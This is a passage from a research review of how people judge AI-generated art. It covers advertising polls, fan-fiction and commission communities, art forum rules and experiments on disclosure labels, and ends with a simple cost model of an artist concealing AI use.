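Messer had found a similar difference between ideas and finished work in an earlier experiment with 278 people, who all saw the same oil landscape. People thought the painting deserved no less recognition when the artist had brainstormed the idea with a chatbot. When an AI tool had suggested the layout instead, they liked the painting less, thought it less worthy of recognition and were less inclined to call it art. They admired the artist less in both cases.

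YouGov (2026) asked 2,012 British adults in July about AI-generated actors in online adverts. About 69% had seen them, and 76% of that group disliked them, or just over half of all Britons. Of the whole sample, 78% said they would trust a brand less for using such actors, though acceptance depended on what the actors were doing.

| Use of an AI-generated actor in an advert | Britons who find it acceptable |
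|---|---|
| Humour | 45% |
| Background characters | 44% |
| Entertainment or storytelling | 38% |
| Explaining services | 30% |
| Demonstrating products | 23% |
| Promoting financial claims | 7% |
| Promoting health claims | 6% |

The advertiser hopes to profit in every row, so profit can't explain why acceptance falls from 45% to 6%, nor could it explain the large differences in the American poll about film. The danger of misleading viewers is a better explanation. A fake patient who praises a pill gives them false evidence that it works, while a fake commuter in the background of a joke persuades them of little. A fake person demonstrating a vacuum cleaner falls in between.

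Almost everyone in the British poll (94%) wanted companies to disclose AI-generated actors. Some of the people who accept them for humour probably assume they would know the actors were AI-generated. Lost work for human actors may matter too, but it doesn't explain the order of the rows very well, because an actor can lose a comic role as easily as a role in an advert for pills.

Younger adults were harsher in both countries. Two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 29 viewed AI advertising negatively, compared with 38% of those aged 45 to 59. In Britain, 83% of people aged 18 to 34 would trust a brand less for using AI-generated actors, compared with 74% of people over 55. Gallup also notes that Americans have become less positive about AI as they have grown more familiar with it. This resembles Bara's result, but someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing anything about training data.

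Attitudes in America also differed by party. About 59% of Democrats viewed AI advertising negatively, compared with 36% of Republicans. Republicans are also more inclined to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so some of the opposition to commercial AI may reflect what people think of companies. Neither poll included questions about an individual seller, or about the same image in a free poster or a private greetings card, so the polls don't measure how much of the dislike comes from the commercial purpose.

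### Whether the results fit together

People may expect less authenticity from commercial work and still think it wrong to profit from AI. That would explain how AI could do less damage to stock images than to expressive art while people also objected to earning money from generated pictures. Messer's results support the first idea, because people found stock images less authentic even when the artist had worked alone. Bara's results support the second more weakly, because they show that an explanation made earning money less acceptable but don't show how acceptable people had found it before.

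This explanation fits the findings of Lee and colleagues less well, because their participants rated AI as more appropriate for adverts. If participants meant morally appropriate, they disagreed with the idea that commercial use is worse, but if they meant suitable, there is no conflict.

The three studies also made different comparisons. Lee and colleagues, like Messer, compared art with commercial kinds of picture, whereas Bara's participants considered what somebody might gain from a single kind, an Impressionist-style artwork. One explanation is that people hold art to a higher standard than advertising, and within art may judge a sale more harshly than private enjoyment. Someone might not mind an AI-generated supermarket leaflet but still resent an AI-generated print at an art fair, even though both are commercial, because the print is presented as art and competes with other art, while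 most people never thought of the leaflet as art. This explanation probably reconciles the results best, although none of the three studies tested it directly.

Knowledge of how AI is trained could also explain some of the difference. Lee and colleagues described the AI's role to their participants, and Messer described what the artist did with it, but neither gave an explanation of training like the one Bara's participants read. If people object to profit mainly because they think the seller benefits from other artists' work, they would object only if they knew about the training. This would also help explain why artists such as P3 and P11, who had thought about training data for years, cared so much about profit. However, many people now know something about training too, so the experiments might produce different results today.

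People's moral judgements of AI art can differ sharply from their tastes. In workshops for *Using Generative AI to Co-Design Digital Mental Health Interventions With Adolescents*, young people in rural South Africa all preferred pictures they had made with Midjourney to the ones in an existing mental health app, but most thought it was morally unacceptable to generate images because it could disadvantage artists. They were not selling the pictures, so their objection didn't depend on making a profit.

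Prices are also a poor guide to moral opinion, because a few enthusiastic bidders can make an auction succeed even if many people disapprove of it. A Christie's auction of AI art in early 2025 raised more than $700,000, beating its estimates, while over 6,000 artists protested about the use of copyrighted work to train the models, according to Scientific American.

Dislike of AI art also varies from one setting to another. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025) combined 49 results from 26 studies of how AI affects judgements based on what people know about a picture and the meaning they find in it. On average the effect was negative and moderate, but it varied with the viewer's age, the style of the art and where the picture came from. Researchers might well have got different answers about Sorolla-style boats, a fashion image and a set of stock pictures even if they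 had asked identical questions.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose researchers wrote several versions of the story of Anna and her knight. She hangs the generated portrait in her bedroom, posts it online for free, or sells a print for thirty dollars. She tells anyone who sees it that she used AI, or she doesn't mention it. The developer trained the model on pictures from artists who had agreed and been paid, or scraped the pictures without asking. Three purposes, two disclosure options and two ways of getting the training pictures make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions.

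Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, so the contrast between the bedroom version and the sale couldn't influence the answers. Participants would first rate how right or wrong Anna's action was. They could then say separately how much they liked the picture, how authentic it seemed and what they would pay for it. Asking about morality first would stop the other questions from affecting the most important answer.

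Anna should spend the same time on the prompt in every version of the story, and all participants should see the same picture. In the bedroom version, disclosure could mean telling a visiting friend who admires the knight. The story should also say that Anna would never have hired an artist. The buyer might otherwise have bought somebody else's print, so the researchers could add that the buyer hadn't been looking for one.

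The different views of AI art would then lead to different predictions.

| If people care mainly about | The ratings should show |
|---|---|
| Profit | The sale rated worst, whatever Anna discloses and however the developer trained the model |
| Consent and payment for training | The scraped model rated worse, with little difference between the three purposes |
| Honesty towards buyers | The sale rated worst mainly when Anna says nothing about AI |
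| Human contribution | Little difference between any of the versions, because Anna does the same work in all of them |

Real people's judgments would probably be a mixture. For instance, they might object to the scraped model in every version but object most when Anna sells the print, which would fit Bara's finding that learning about the training made earning money look especially bad.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. A reasonable target is 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than Lee and colleagues found between adverts and artworks. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the target size (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed for each purpose is then

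2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Three purposes need about 1,180 people in all, or roughly 98 for each version of the story. So few are enough for each version because a comparison between the bedroom and the sale uses all four versions of both. The first study by Lee and colleagues had about 140 people in each group, and a study of that size would miss a difference of 0.2 about six times in ten.

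Testing all three pairs of purposes at the 5% level would make a false positive more likely. A common correction is to divide the 5% by three, which would require about 524 people for each purpose, or around 1,570 altogether.

It is harder to test whether scraping worsens people's judgments of a sale more than their judgments of private use. This means comparing two gaps, each with its own random error and each estimated from only half of the participants. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the gaps, the researchers would need about 4,700 people, four times as many as in the basic design.

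The design also can't show whether people object to selling AI pictures or to selling art in general. In Messer's experiment, profit reduced the perceived authenticity of an artist who worked alone more than that of an artist who used AI. To test this, some participants could judge Anna for selling a knight she had painted by hand. If they disapproved of that sale just as much, the objection would have little to do with AI. This test would also compare two gaps, so it too would need about 4,700 people, half of whom would read about the painted knight. At Messer's average payment of $1.20 each, paying them would cost less than $6,000.

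## Fan works, hobby communities and commissions

Much amateur art falls between private use and business. Fans post stories free for strangers to read, draw birthday presents for people they know only online, and take small payments for portraits of each other's characters. If some of them use an ordinary image generator, whose developer trained it without asking artists, how someone judges that use depends heavily on which objection to AI art they hold.

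| What a fan does | If profit is the problem | If training without consent is the problem | If human contribution decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates a picture of a favourite character and posts it for free | Acceptable | Wrong | Hard to defend |
| Writes a long story, generates a cover for it and posts both for free | Acceptable | Wrong | Mostly acceptable |
| Draws a friend's character for $20 and lets AI add the colours | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable if the artist directs the colouring |

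Fans were arguing about money and copying long before image generators existed, and their older customs explain a lot about how they treat AI.

### Gifts, credit and small sales

Fan fiction is writing about characters that somebody else invented, such as Captain Kirk. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and sits on a fan organisation's legal committee, described its customs in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Writers give their stories away, and readers offer comments, recommendations and sometimes stories of their own in return. Researchers call this a gift economy. Because credit is the writers' main reward, plagiarism is one of the worst things a fan can do.

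Fans avoid selling their stories partly because a story that earns nothing is easier to defend as fair use. They can also object to a sale when copyright is hardly an issue, as they did with *Fifty Shades of Grey*. E.L. James first posted the novel for free as fan fiction about *Twilight*, then changed the characters' names and sold it. Little of *Twilight* remained in the book, but fans were angry that James had taken a gift out of the community to sell it and hadn't acknowledged the readers whose comments had helped to shape it.

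FanLib, a company that tried to make money from fan fiction, met a similar reaction and lasted only from 2007 to 2008. Around the same time, fans began building Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site funded by donations and run by volunteers. As Black and Jacobs note in *Fans and AI* (2025), AO3 strictly enforces a rule against seeking payment for the works it hosts.

Fans tolerate some small payments. Those who printed *Star Trek* magazines in the 1960s had costs to recover, and fan artists today take commissions. Fan artists condemn tracing, although one artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* distinguished it from using a "publicly available base". Using a base also involves copying someone's lines, but the person who drew them shared them for others to build on.

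### Breaking the customs without money

Cisternino and Radillo (2025), in *(Un)Creation*, argue that AI conflicts with fan culture even when nobody earns anything and the generator comes from a non-profit developer. Their main reason is that the worth of a fan's gift lies partly in the work that went into it. A fan might spend three evenings drawing a friend's favourite character. A generated picture may look just as good, but it takes much less of the giver's time.

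They also have to explain why fans may borrow Captain Kirk if developers may not borrow fan art. They answer that fans borrow to celebrate a work and often bring it new customers, while developers use art to build a product that competes with artists. This is a reasonable distinction between fans and developers, but it is less useful for judging a fan who generates a picture of Kirk out of love for *Star Trek*, because that fan has the same motive as other fans.

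Cisternino and Radillo are unsure about fan works made partly with AI. They first suggest that a writer who adds AI pictures to a story keeps human creation at the centre, though the writer could have asked an artist. Later they argue that AI conflicts with fan values even when it only supplements human work. Their argument is theoretical, not based on a survey, and other researchers disagree. Cisternino and Radillo cite Martine Mussies, who thinks it no longer matters who made a picture, because fans use pictures to take part in a community. Black and Jacobs describe an essay by Jing Bai, who reports that some anime fans treat the AI that generates their characters much like a fellow fan.

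Even entirely private use can hurt someone. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes a complaint by a fan writer who had posted a chapter every two weeks for years. One devoted reader was pasting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one while waiting for hers. The writer said "it hurt my chest". The reader sold nothing and took no income from her. But the reader had, without asking, given a machine a story she meant as a gift to people, and had treated her next chapter as something a machine could supply.

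Fans have objected to commercial uses as well. In 2023, they discovered that the paid writing tool Sudowrite could reproduce the conventions of the Omegaverse, a fictional setting that fans had invented. Its language models had presumably learned them from fan fiction. In late 2024, an entrepreneur copied hundreds of stories from AO3 to a for-profit website and added AI-generated covers and audio. Many writers responded by restricting access to their stories, for example by hiding them from people without AO3 accounts. Both cases involved profit and a lack of permission, so they don't show which bothered fans more.

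Permission matters to fans in non-commercial projects too. *FicSim* (2025) presents a collection of fan fiction for testing language software. The researchers asked each writer individually for permission before including a story and, after consulting fans, promised not to train models on the collection.

### Writers object more than readers

*Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 157 adult fan-fiction readers and writers between May and July 2024. The researchers discarded another 332 responses, about two-thirds of the total, as the work of bots. Asked about the growing use of AI in fan fiction, 43% of participants opposed it, 26% were cautious but open-minded, 24% said it depended on how people used it, and only two people were excited.

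Of the 67 opponents, 56 were writers. About 62% of the 90 writers in the survey were opposed, compared with roughly one in six of the people who only read. Hardly anyone earns money from fan fiction, so lost income can't explain much of this gap. Writers may instead fear losing readers, and 15 of them described AI as something that other people use and that writers have to compete with. One participant worried that young girls would stop writing because they couldn't keep up.

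Writers may also care more about how people write. Participants who had been in the community for over ten years objected more than newcomers to all but the most minor uses of AI. Most participants accepted some help from AI, though, and 83% would read a story whose author had used it only to check spelling and grammar. The data are more than two years old and come from a convenience sample recruited through fan mailing lists, chat servers and social media.

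### Stories for an audience of one

Researchers can rarely see what people make with AI in private. Gupta and colleagues were able to by studying WildChat, a public collection of conversations with two versions of ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. Users could chat for free, without an account, if they agreed to let researchers publish what they typed.

The collection's first release contains 573,453 conversations in English. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to sort them and found that 34% included a request for fiction. Of these, 49% involved fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit, with some overlap. The researchers read 300 conversations themselves to check the sorting. The model had missed about three in ten of the explicit ones and wrongly flagged some others, so the true share may be closer to a third.

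Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers the share involving fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The 49% is therefore a share of conversations, not of people. The most prolific user began almost the same story about characters from the game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months. ChatGPT probably didn't replace a human writer in this case, because no writer would have taken on that work.

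The users also put some work into their stories. The median opening prompt was 103 words long, and one user kept revising a time-travel romance for a couple of weeks, adding a magical scarf and a murderous father. Someone who cares about human contribution might give them some credit for this, though ChatGPT wrote most of the prose.

Gupta and colleagues worry about what they call the "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs a story and reads it without involving another person. Anyone who shares this worry should object less to a generated story if its maker shows it to friends, which reverses the usual preference for private over public use. But the researchers don't know whether WildChat's users shared their stories, and some could have been preparing a game for friends.

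The sample is also unusual, because the chatbots were on a website for people interested in machine learning, and the lack of a login may have attracted people who wanted explicit material. The users wrote text with models that are now old, so private image-making today could look quite different. The study does not measure what people think of these uses. *AI, gaming fandom, and reshaping the fan fiction landscape* examines online discussions in three gaming fandoms and among users of two chatbot apps. It describes fans who enjoy the freedom of interactive stories and many others who hold back because of AI's biases and possible harms.

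### Drawing live to prove authorship

People who could generate a picture themselves sometimes pay an artist because they want a person to make it. In one Chinese online community, buyers commission anime-style portraits for birthdays or as social media avatars. These commissions are for the buyer's personal use but are commercial work for the artist. *But Can You Draw It Live?* examines what happens in this community when someone suspects an artist of secretly using AI.

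Members of the community mainly object to paying for hours of handwork that the artist never did, not to artists earning money. They also worry that artists will put a buyer's character designs into an AI model without permission, so consent matters for the buyer's ideas as well as for other artists' pictures. Being honest about using AI wouldn't resolve every objection, because the community expects artists to oppose AI publicly. But members disagree about what counts as using it. For example, some accept AI for ideas or pose references, and others don't.

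Artists and their accusers settle disputes over AI use with an "AI duidu", a bet on whether the artist can draw a comparable picture live. The accuser may be the person who bought the picture, but is often another artist or buyer who came across it online. Either side can propose the bet, and accused artists do so surprisingly often. The two sides agree on rules, and each usually gives an intermediary a stake, typically two or three times the price of one of the artist's commissions. In one case, each side put up 800 yuan. In other bets, the stake is a public apology.

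The artist then draws on a livestream. The accuser usually sets a subject similar to the disputed picture, and often reveals it only once the stream has begun so the artist has no time to generate a reference. Viewers watch the artist's screen, and stricter versions add a second camera on the hands and desk. One set of rules limited toilet breaks to five minutes. Streams now normally last two hours, though some have run overnight.

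Afterwards, experienced buyers and recognised artists vote on whether AI helped make the original picture. To qualify, they may have to show payment records or a platform's certificate. Voters look more at technique, such as how the artist builds up a draft, chooses colours and draws hair, than at whether the two pictures resemble each other. An odd mistake in both pictures can count against the artist, because it suggests copying from a generated image. In the case with the 800-yuan stakes, 252 of 287 voters decided the artist had used AI.

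A livestream is better evidence than a recording, which AI can now fake, but it tests whether the artist could have drawn the picture rather than whether they did. It works best against people who can barely draw, since a skilled artist who used AI to save time might pass easily. Someone could also hire a better artist to draw in their place. An honest artist might fail because they are nervous, or because they normally take long breaks and make many corrections. Some artists avoid correcting a line on camera in case it looks suspicious.

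A mistaken accusation harms the accused artist most. If they refuse the bet, people may take it as a confession. If they accept, they have to draw for hours in front of a sometimes hostile audience, and one did so for four hours after a full day's work. The accuser's stake is meant to compensate an artist who wins, but money can't undo public ridicule, and the community has few ways to restore a reputation. One accused artist, whose dispute ended up with the intermediary running off with the money, reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case. Even artists who have never been accused now keep sketches and recordings as a precaution, and may avoid new styles.

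Accusers take some risk too, because others may criticise them if the artist wins, but artists seem to win rarely. The cases listed for the study's participants include ten wins for the accuser, eight cancellations and two that were still running, but no wins for the artist. One participant estimated that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves this way. Another pointed out that people rarely challenge artists whose pictures look fine, so a high rate of guilty verdicts doesn't prove that the method is accurate.

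The researchers found 17 women aged 18 to 32 through posts about duidus on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and interviewed each for about an hour. Eleven had been accusers and five intermediaries, including two who had been both, but only three were accused artists. The study is good evidence of how duidus work and what the interviewees value, but with so few accused artists it probably understates the harm to those who did nothing wrong. Most interviewees still thought the practice useful, mainly because it deters people from quietly using AI.

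### What art students heard from clients

Other buyers are happy for artists to use AI. *Confrontation or Acceptance* (Zhang and Li, 2024) draws on interviews with 20 first-year students at a Chinese art college in May and June 2024. One student had a client who encouraged the use of AI for a logo and explained how to do it better. Other clients wanted high quality and preferred artists to avoid AI, or at least hide it. According to the students, the general public was fairly neutral, but fans of anime, comics and games were mostly hostile, as were people who used personal commission platforms.

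This would make using AI riskier for a small personal commission than for a company logo, even though the company has more to gain financially. The students usually drew by hand when making art for themselves, because they wanted to express their own feelings, and were more willing to use AI for paid work. This is the opposite of the rule that personal use is fine and profit is not. But the students didn't necessarily think it wrong for others to generate pictures, and some thought the public could enjoy making their own AI avatars.

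A few students also admitted to hiding their use of AI, which is what the buyers in the duidu study fear. One sometimes handed in generated work when short of time and hoped the recipient wouldn't notice. Another always edited the picture at the end so that nobody could tell.

These interviews are from 2024, and the students described the opinions of clients and audiences second-hand. Zhang and Li recruited students through other students at a single college, and they suspect that people who disliked AI were less likely to take part. Newer research supports some of what the students reported. The duidu study, whose participants included buyers, found that hostility was still strong in one anime art community in 2026. The Chinese digital painters whom researchers followed until 2025 also described clients who took AI sketches for granted, so the gap between commercial clients and fans may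 have persisted.

### What art forums ban

Community rules show what people will tolerate in a shared space. Three studies have examined the rules of subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) looked at 57 art forums and found that 24 banned AI images, 33 didn't mention AI, and none explicitly allowed it. The forums with bans had more posts whose authors admitted to using AI (4,458 against 1,540). Moderators may have introduced the bans because AI pictures kept appearing, or these forums may simply have been busier, so the difference doesn't mean the bans failed.

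*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) covers a wider range of forums, including some devoted to AI art. It sorts them into those that ban AI content, those that allow it on conditions, those centred on AI, and those that don't mention it. Some forums set conditions such as labelling AI posts or limiting each person to one a week. One AI anime forum accepts only generated pictures, and another AI art forum forbids users from questioning whether a picture is AI-made.

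Moderators have different reasons for their rules on AI content. *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of communities across Reddit, quotes one community that removes AI content because of ethical concerns and the animator Hayao Miyazaki's opposition. Another forbids fake pictures of the footballer Leah Williamson, whether made with AI or Photoshop. Selling such a picture might make it worse, but a free one could embarrass her just as much.

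None of the categories or sample rules that these studies describe separates personal from commercial use. A ban on AI images usually applies to hobbyists who aren't selling anything as well as to artists looking for customers, so many art forums are stricter about free sharing than someone who objects only to profit would be. But a forum can ban something without its members thinking it immoral. A watercolour forum might also ban photographs, and moderators may just want to avoid too many quickly made pictures. The rules also don't cover images that members make but never post.

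Cisternino and Radillo note that many fan conventions have banned the sale of AI-generated works after complaints from attendees. Such a ban leaves people free to generate pictures for themselves, but it stops them from selling AI prints at the convention, where handmade prints can still be sold.

### Charities and museums

There is very little evidence about how people judge AI art by charities, museums and other non-profit organisations. The research on fans, forums and commissions doesn't cover them, and the large polls on film and advertising covered film-makers and businesses. The Creative Commons survey covered Americans' views on charitable uses, but it dates from 2009 and the question wasn't about AI.

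Fan customs are a poor guide to attitudes about other non-profit uses, because charities often pay for their illustrations. Donors might be pleased if a charity generated a picture for a leaflet and spent the illustrator's fee on medicine. They might also trust the charity less if the picture showed a sick child who doesn't exist. Museums have a different problem, since their visitors expect to be told what is authentic. These differences between non-profit uses could matter more to people than the absence of profit.

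## Whether disclosure makes AI use more acceptable

People who disagree on most other questions about AI art often want it labelled. P4, the social media user who accepted that people will generate images regardless, wanted them to disclose it, and P11 wanted labels even on images posted for free. If labels would satisfy most critics, their objection to commercial use might be an objection to sellers hiding their use of AI.

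### How many people want labels

In the Netherlands, 76% of people think it is important to state clearly whether AI made a piece of music, up from 68% in 2025 and 59% in 2024, according to NVPI's *Muziekmonitor* (2026). NVPI is a music trade body and has an interest in the result, because the music business competes with AI songs. However, the research firm GfK ran the survey, which questioned 2,170 people aged 13 or over online, and the question was reasonably neutral. It was also easy to say yes to, because listeners give up nothing when music is labelled.

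The same survey suggests that some people want to know about AI use without wanting to avoid it. When asked how far artists should be allowed to use AI in making music, about 30% of respondents said never, 26% accepted it for technical support, 12% for inspiration and 8% for everything, while 25% didn't know. If 46% accept some use and 76% want labels, at least 22% must hold both opinions. Fans of dance music were more likely to want labels (84%) than to think it important that a real person made the music (76%), while the reverse was true of fans of Dutch-language popular and folk music (66% and 78%).

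A Russian poll in November 2026 found even more demand for disclosure. According to Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026), 93% thought it necessary to mark AI-made works in some way, and 59% thought people in creative professions shouldn't use AI in their work. The streaming service KION Music and the technology site Hi-Tech Mail sponsored the poll, though CNews' *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026) credits the results to MTS, the telecoms company behind KION Music. Sostav gives no sample size and doesn't explain how the sponsors found respondents, who may have been mostly the sponsors' own users.

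The share of Russians who want AI content labelled is probably closer to three-quarters than to 93%. In a stronger poll, the state-owned pollster VTsIOM telephoned 1,600 adults in July and found that 77% wanted labels on products, images and decisions that come from AI, up from 69% in 2023, according to РИА Новости's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают необходимым маркировать ИИ-контент* (2026). That question covers far more than art, but a music-marketing agency that surveyed people in large Russian cities also found that just over 75% wanted labels on fully AI-generated tracks, according to Piter.tv's *Более 75% слушателей захотели знать о маркировке ИИ музыки*.

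Demand for disclosure is similar in advertising. According to the headline of Sostav's *77% россиян считают, что маркировка нейроконтента в рекламе должна быть обязательной* (2026), 77% of Russians want compulsory labels on AI content in adverts. In Britain, 94% of people told YouGov that companies should disclose AI-generated actors.

### What people say about their own work

People seem less keen to label their own work. TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* reports a survey from summer 2026 in which many people said they would keep quiet about using AI but believed that others should disclose it. The "half" in the title is 46%. The survey was run by Use.AI, which sells access to AI models and so benefits if people come to see AI use as normal. Use.AI surveyed 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, the UK and Latin America, but didn't say in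 its press release how it chose them or give a margin of error, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. The questions were about work in general rather than art.

Both articles present the result as a contradiction, because 54% said that other people should disclose their use of AI. But 46% and 54% add up to 100%, so everyone who wanted disclosure from others might also have been willing to disclose their own use. Some respondents probably did have a double standard, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

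Some people may also keep quiet about using AI because they sincerely think of the work as their own and see nothing to disclose, rather than out of dishonesty. In the survey, 69% of respondents said that work belonged to them if they had given the instructions and approved the final version, and 74% said so if they had revised what the AI produced.

Fewer people admit to having already passed off AI work. In a YouGov poll, 11% of Americans, and 21% of those under 30, said they had submitted AI-produced work as their own. The true share could be higher, since this is embarrassing to admit. Many of the others may never have had the opportunity. Neither survey is strong evidence about artists, but the Envato survey, in which over half of creatives didn't tell clients about AI, is more relevant to them.

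### How an AI label changes people's opinions

Artists who don't disclose that they used AI may expect people to think less of the work if they knew. Researchers test for this disclosure penalty by showing everyone the same work and telling some people that AI made it and others that a person did.

Labelling a painting as AI-made lowers its perceived price and skill more than it lowers how much people like it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 participants rated 28 images, half of which were randomly labelled as AI-made. The label lowered ratings of how expensive an image seemed by 0.45 points and how skilful it seemed by 0.30, but lowered liking by only 0.12. Over 70% of participants said they couldn't have told AI-made from human-made images without the labels.

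Those participants saw both labels one after another, so they could compare them. When Horton and colleagues gave different people different labels, the effects on price and skill remained, but many of the others disappeared. In a third experiment, 405 people read that two paintings were physical works for sale at a private gallery. They thought the paintings were worth less if told that AI had made them, but found them no less colourful or complex. A gallery that discloses AI use could therefore lose money even if its customers find the paintings just as colourful and complex.

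An eye-tracking experiment supports this. Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, showed 92 American students 24 biblical scenes generated with DALL-E 2. They told half of the students that AI had made the pictures and told the other half, falsely, that art students had. The first group rated the pictures clearly lower, but the researchers found no difference between the groups in how long their eyes rested on each spot, how widely they explored the picture, how often they blinked or how far their pupils opened. With 92 people, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, less careful looking doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings.

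Results for writing are less consistent. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), which reports early experiments on ChatGPT's output, Raj, Berg and Seamans asked 1,383 Americans to read a short piece about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the Mona Lisa. Ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment did not differ meaningfully between readers who thought the writer was ChatGPT and those who thought it was "an author", for either fiction or non-fiction.

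Raj and colleagues then gave 1,342 people a ChatGPT poem about impermanence, regret or memory, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or "a poet". This time the AI label lowered all three ratings, but by only 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from poems written in the first person, even though the third-person versions were nearly identical. Perhaps readers thought it inappropriate for a machine to express feelings such as regret as its own. However, the difference between first and third person was statistically significant only for enjoyment, and they described the experiments as exploratory.

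A later study got a different result for stories. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that disclosure lowered ratings of both creative stories and argumentative essays, especially when AI had generated content rather than helped in smaller ways. Disclosure also made readers disagree more about the same piece. The two studies may not conflict, because people wrote these texts with varying amounts of AI help, whereas ChatGPT wrote everything in the earlier experiments.

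Surveys that ask people to predict their own reactions also find differences between art forms. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 to imagine learning that AI had made something they already liked. For a painting, 49% said they would like it less and 48% said their opinion wouldn't change. For a song, the figures were 38% and 58%. Among people under 30, 66% said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 or over.

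One way for an artist to avoid the penalty, at least temporarily, is to tell the audience about the AI after the performance. For *What's Behind the Magic?*, Bruen and Jeon (2025) staged four performances by a dancer whose breathing and movements changed the pictures on a screen behind her. Two performances used AI for some of the creative decisions and two didn't. Audiences were told about the technology either before the dance or after they had filled in a survey. In the AI version, people told beforehand rated the visuals lower for artistic merit than people told afterwards, and were more likely to think the visuals looked random.

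This evidence is weak because only 39 people took part, and the key comparison was between audiences of 12 and nine. Each condition had a single performance, so one audience may have enjoyed the evening more for reasons unrelated to disclosure. The researchers also compared answers to 29 questions, and at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two differences. The idea behind the experiment is still useful because it treats the timing of disclosure as something artists can choose.

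### What people assume without a label

Most pictures online have no label, so viewers guess whether AI made them. Chen and colleagues found that viewers tend to think a person made the picture they like best. This held for all 50 pictures in the test, whether AI or a person had made them. Even the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for its biggest fans.

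Respondents chose a favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they may have picked one they already believed to be human-made. To check this, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Readers were about 11 percentage points more likely to say that a person had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. The order of the questions can't fully explain the link between liking a work and believing that a person made it.

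Audiences therefore still form an opinion when an artist says nothing about AI. Saying nothing is more misleading, and more profitable, when the picture is attractive than when it is ugly.

### Honesty may be necessary without being enough

Someone can think it wrong to hide AI use without thinking that disclosure makes the use acceptable. Vegetarians want meat pies to be labelled, but a label doesn't make them approve of the pies. Similarly, some people want AI art to be labelled so that they can avoid it.

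In the Russian poll, 93% of respondents wanted labels and 59% thought creative workers shouldn't use AI, so at least 52% held both opinions. For those people, an honest label would resolve the objection to undisclosed AI use but not the objection to using AI at all. The exact share may not apply to Russians in general.

Gallup's advertising poll is more direct evidence that disclosure isn't enough for every use, since most Americans rejected AI-generated people or voices even with disclosure. The poll can't show how much disclosure helped, because respondents didn't judge the same advert without it.

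A label also addresses some of the main objections to AI art better than others. A buyer who cares about human contribution can use an honest label to decide what the artist deserves. But a label doesn't help an illustrator who has lost a commission, or pay the artists whose pictures the developer trained on. Those whose pictures were used would learn more from disclosure of the training data. A company that announces its use of AI may even annoy these artists more than one that keeps quiet.

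The experiments on labels also leave open whether disclosure makes AI use more morally acceptable. They compare people who think AI made a work with people who think a person did, so they measure how much an artist loses by disclosing AI use, but not whether people think better of the artist for being honest. To test that, researchers would have to tell all participants that AI made the picture, then tell some that the artist had said so and others that the artist had hidden it. Both groups might like the picture equally little and still judge the artist very differently.

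### Personal, non-profit and commercial work

Disclosure starts to matter for personal use when someone other than the maker sees the picture, such as a visitor who admires it or a friend who receives it as a birthday card. If the sender doesn't mention the AI, the friend loses no money but may thank them for time they didn't spend drawing. The polls on labels don't cover cases like this, so there is no good evidence on whether most people would want the card labelled.

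There is also little evidence on non-profit use. P11's remarks and the rules of some art forums show that some people want labels on free work, but not how much a label improves anyone's opinion of it. A question about music on streaming services could cover hobbyists whose songs earn nothing, but respondents were probably thinking mostly of professional musicians and companies.

The most evidence is on commercial use. Large majorities want labels on music and adverts, and an AI label lowers what people think a painting for sale is worth. Disclosure plausibly matters more when money changes hands, because a buyer who isn't told may pay for handwork that nobody did. This hasn't been properly tested, since none of these studies varied both the purpose of a work and the maker's honesty, then asked how right or wrong the use was.

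Messer came closest by varying both the artist's motive and the use of AI, and found that AI use reduced authenticity less for commercial stock images. But participants who read about the AI use learned of it from the researcher, so the artist neither disclosed nor concealed it. The twelve versions of Anna's story would test the effect of disclosure and concealment. If concealment made the sale look much worse but hardly affected judgments of the bedroom picture, that would suggest people object to commercial use partly because they expect sellers to mislead buyers.

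### What silence costs a seller

Suppose Anna sells prints of her generated knight. Disclosing that she used AI would cost her $20, because some buyers would pay less or walk away. If she conceals it, she has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost her $100 in refunds and lost customers. Concealment therefore costs 0.10 × $100 = $10 on average, half as much as disclosure. These numbers are invented, but concealment is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss is less than the cost of disclosing.

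| Chance of exposure | Average cost of concealment if exposure costs $100 | Loss from exposure that would make concealment as costly as a $20 disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $200 |
| 20% | $20 | $100 |
| 50% | $50 | $40 |
| 90% | $90 | About $22 |

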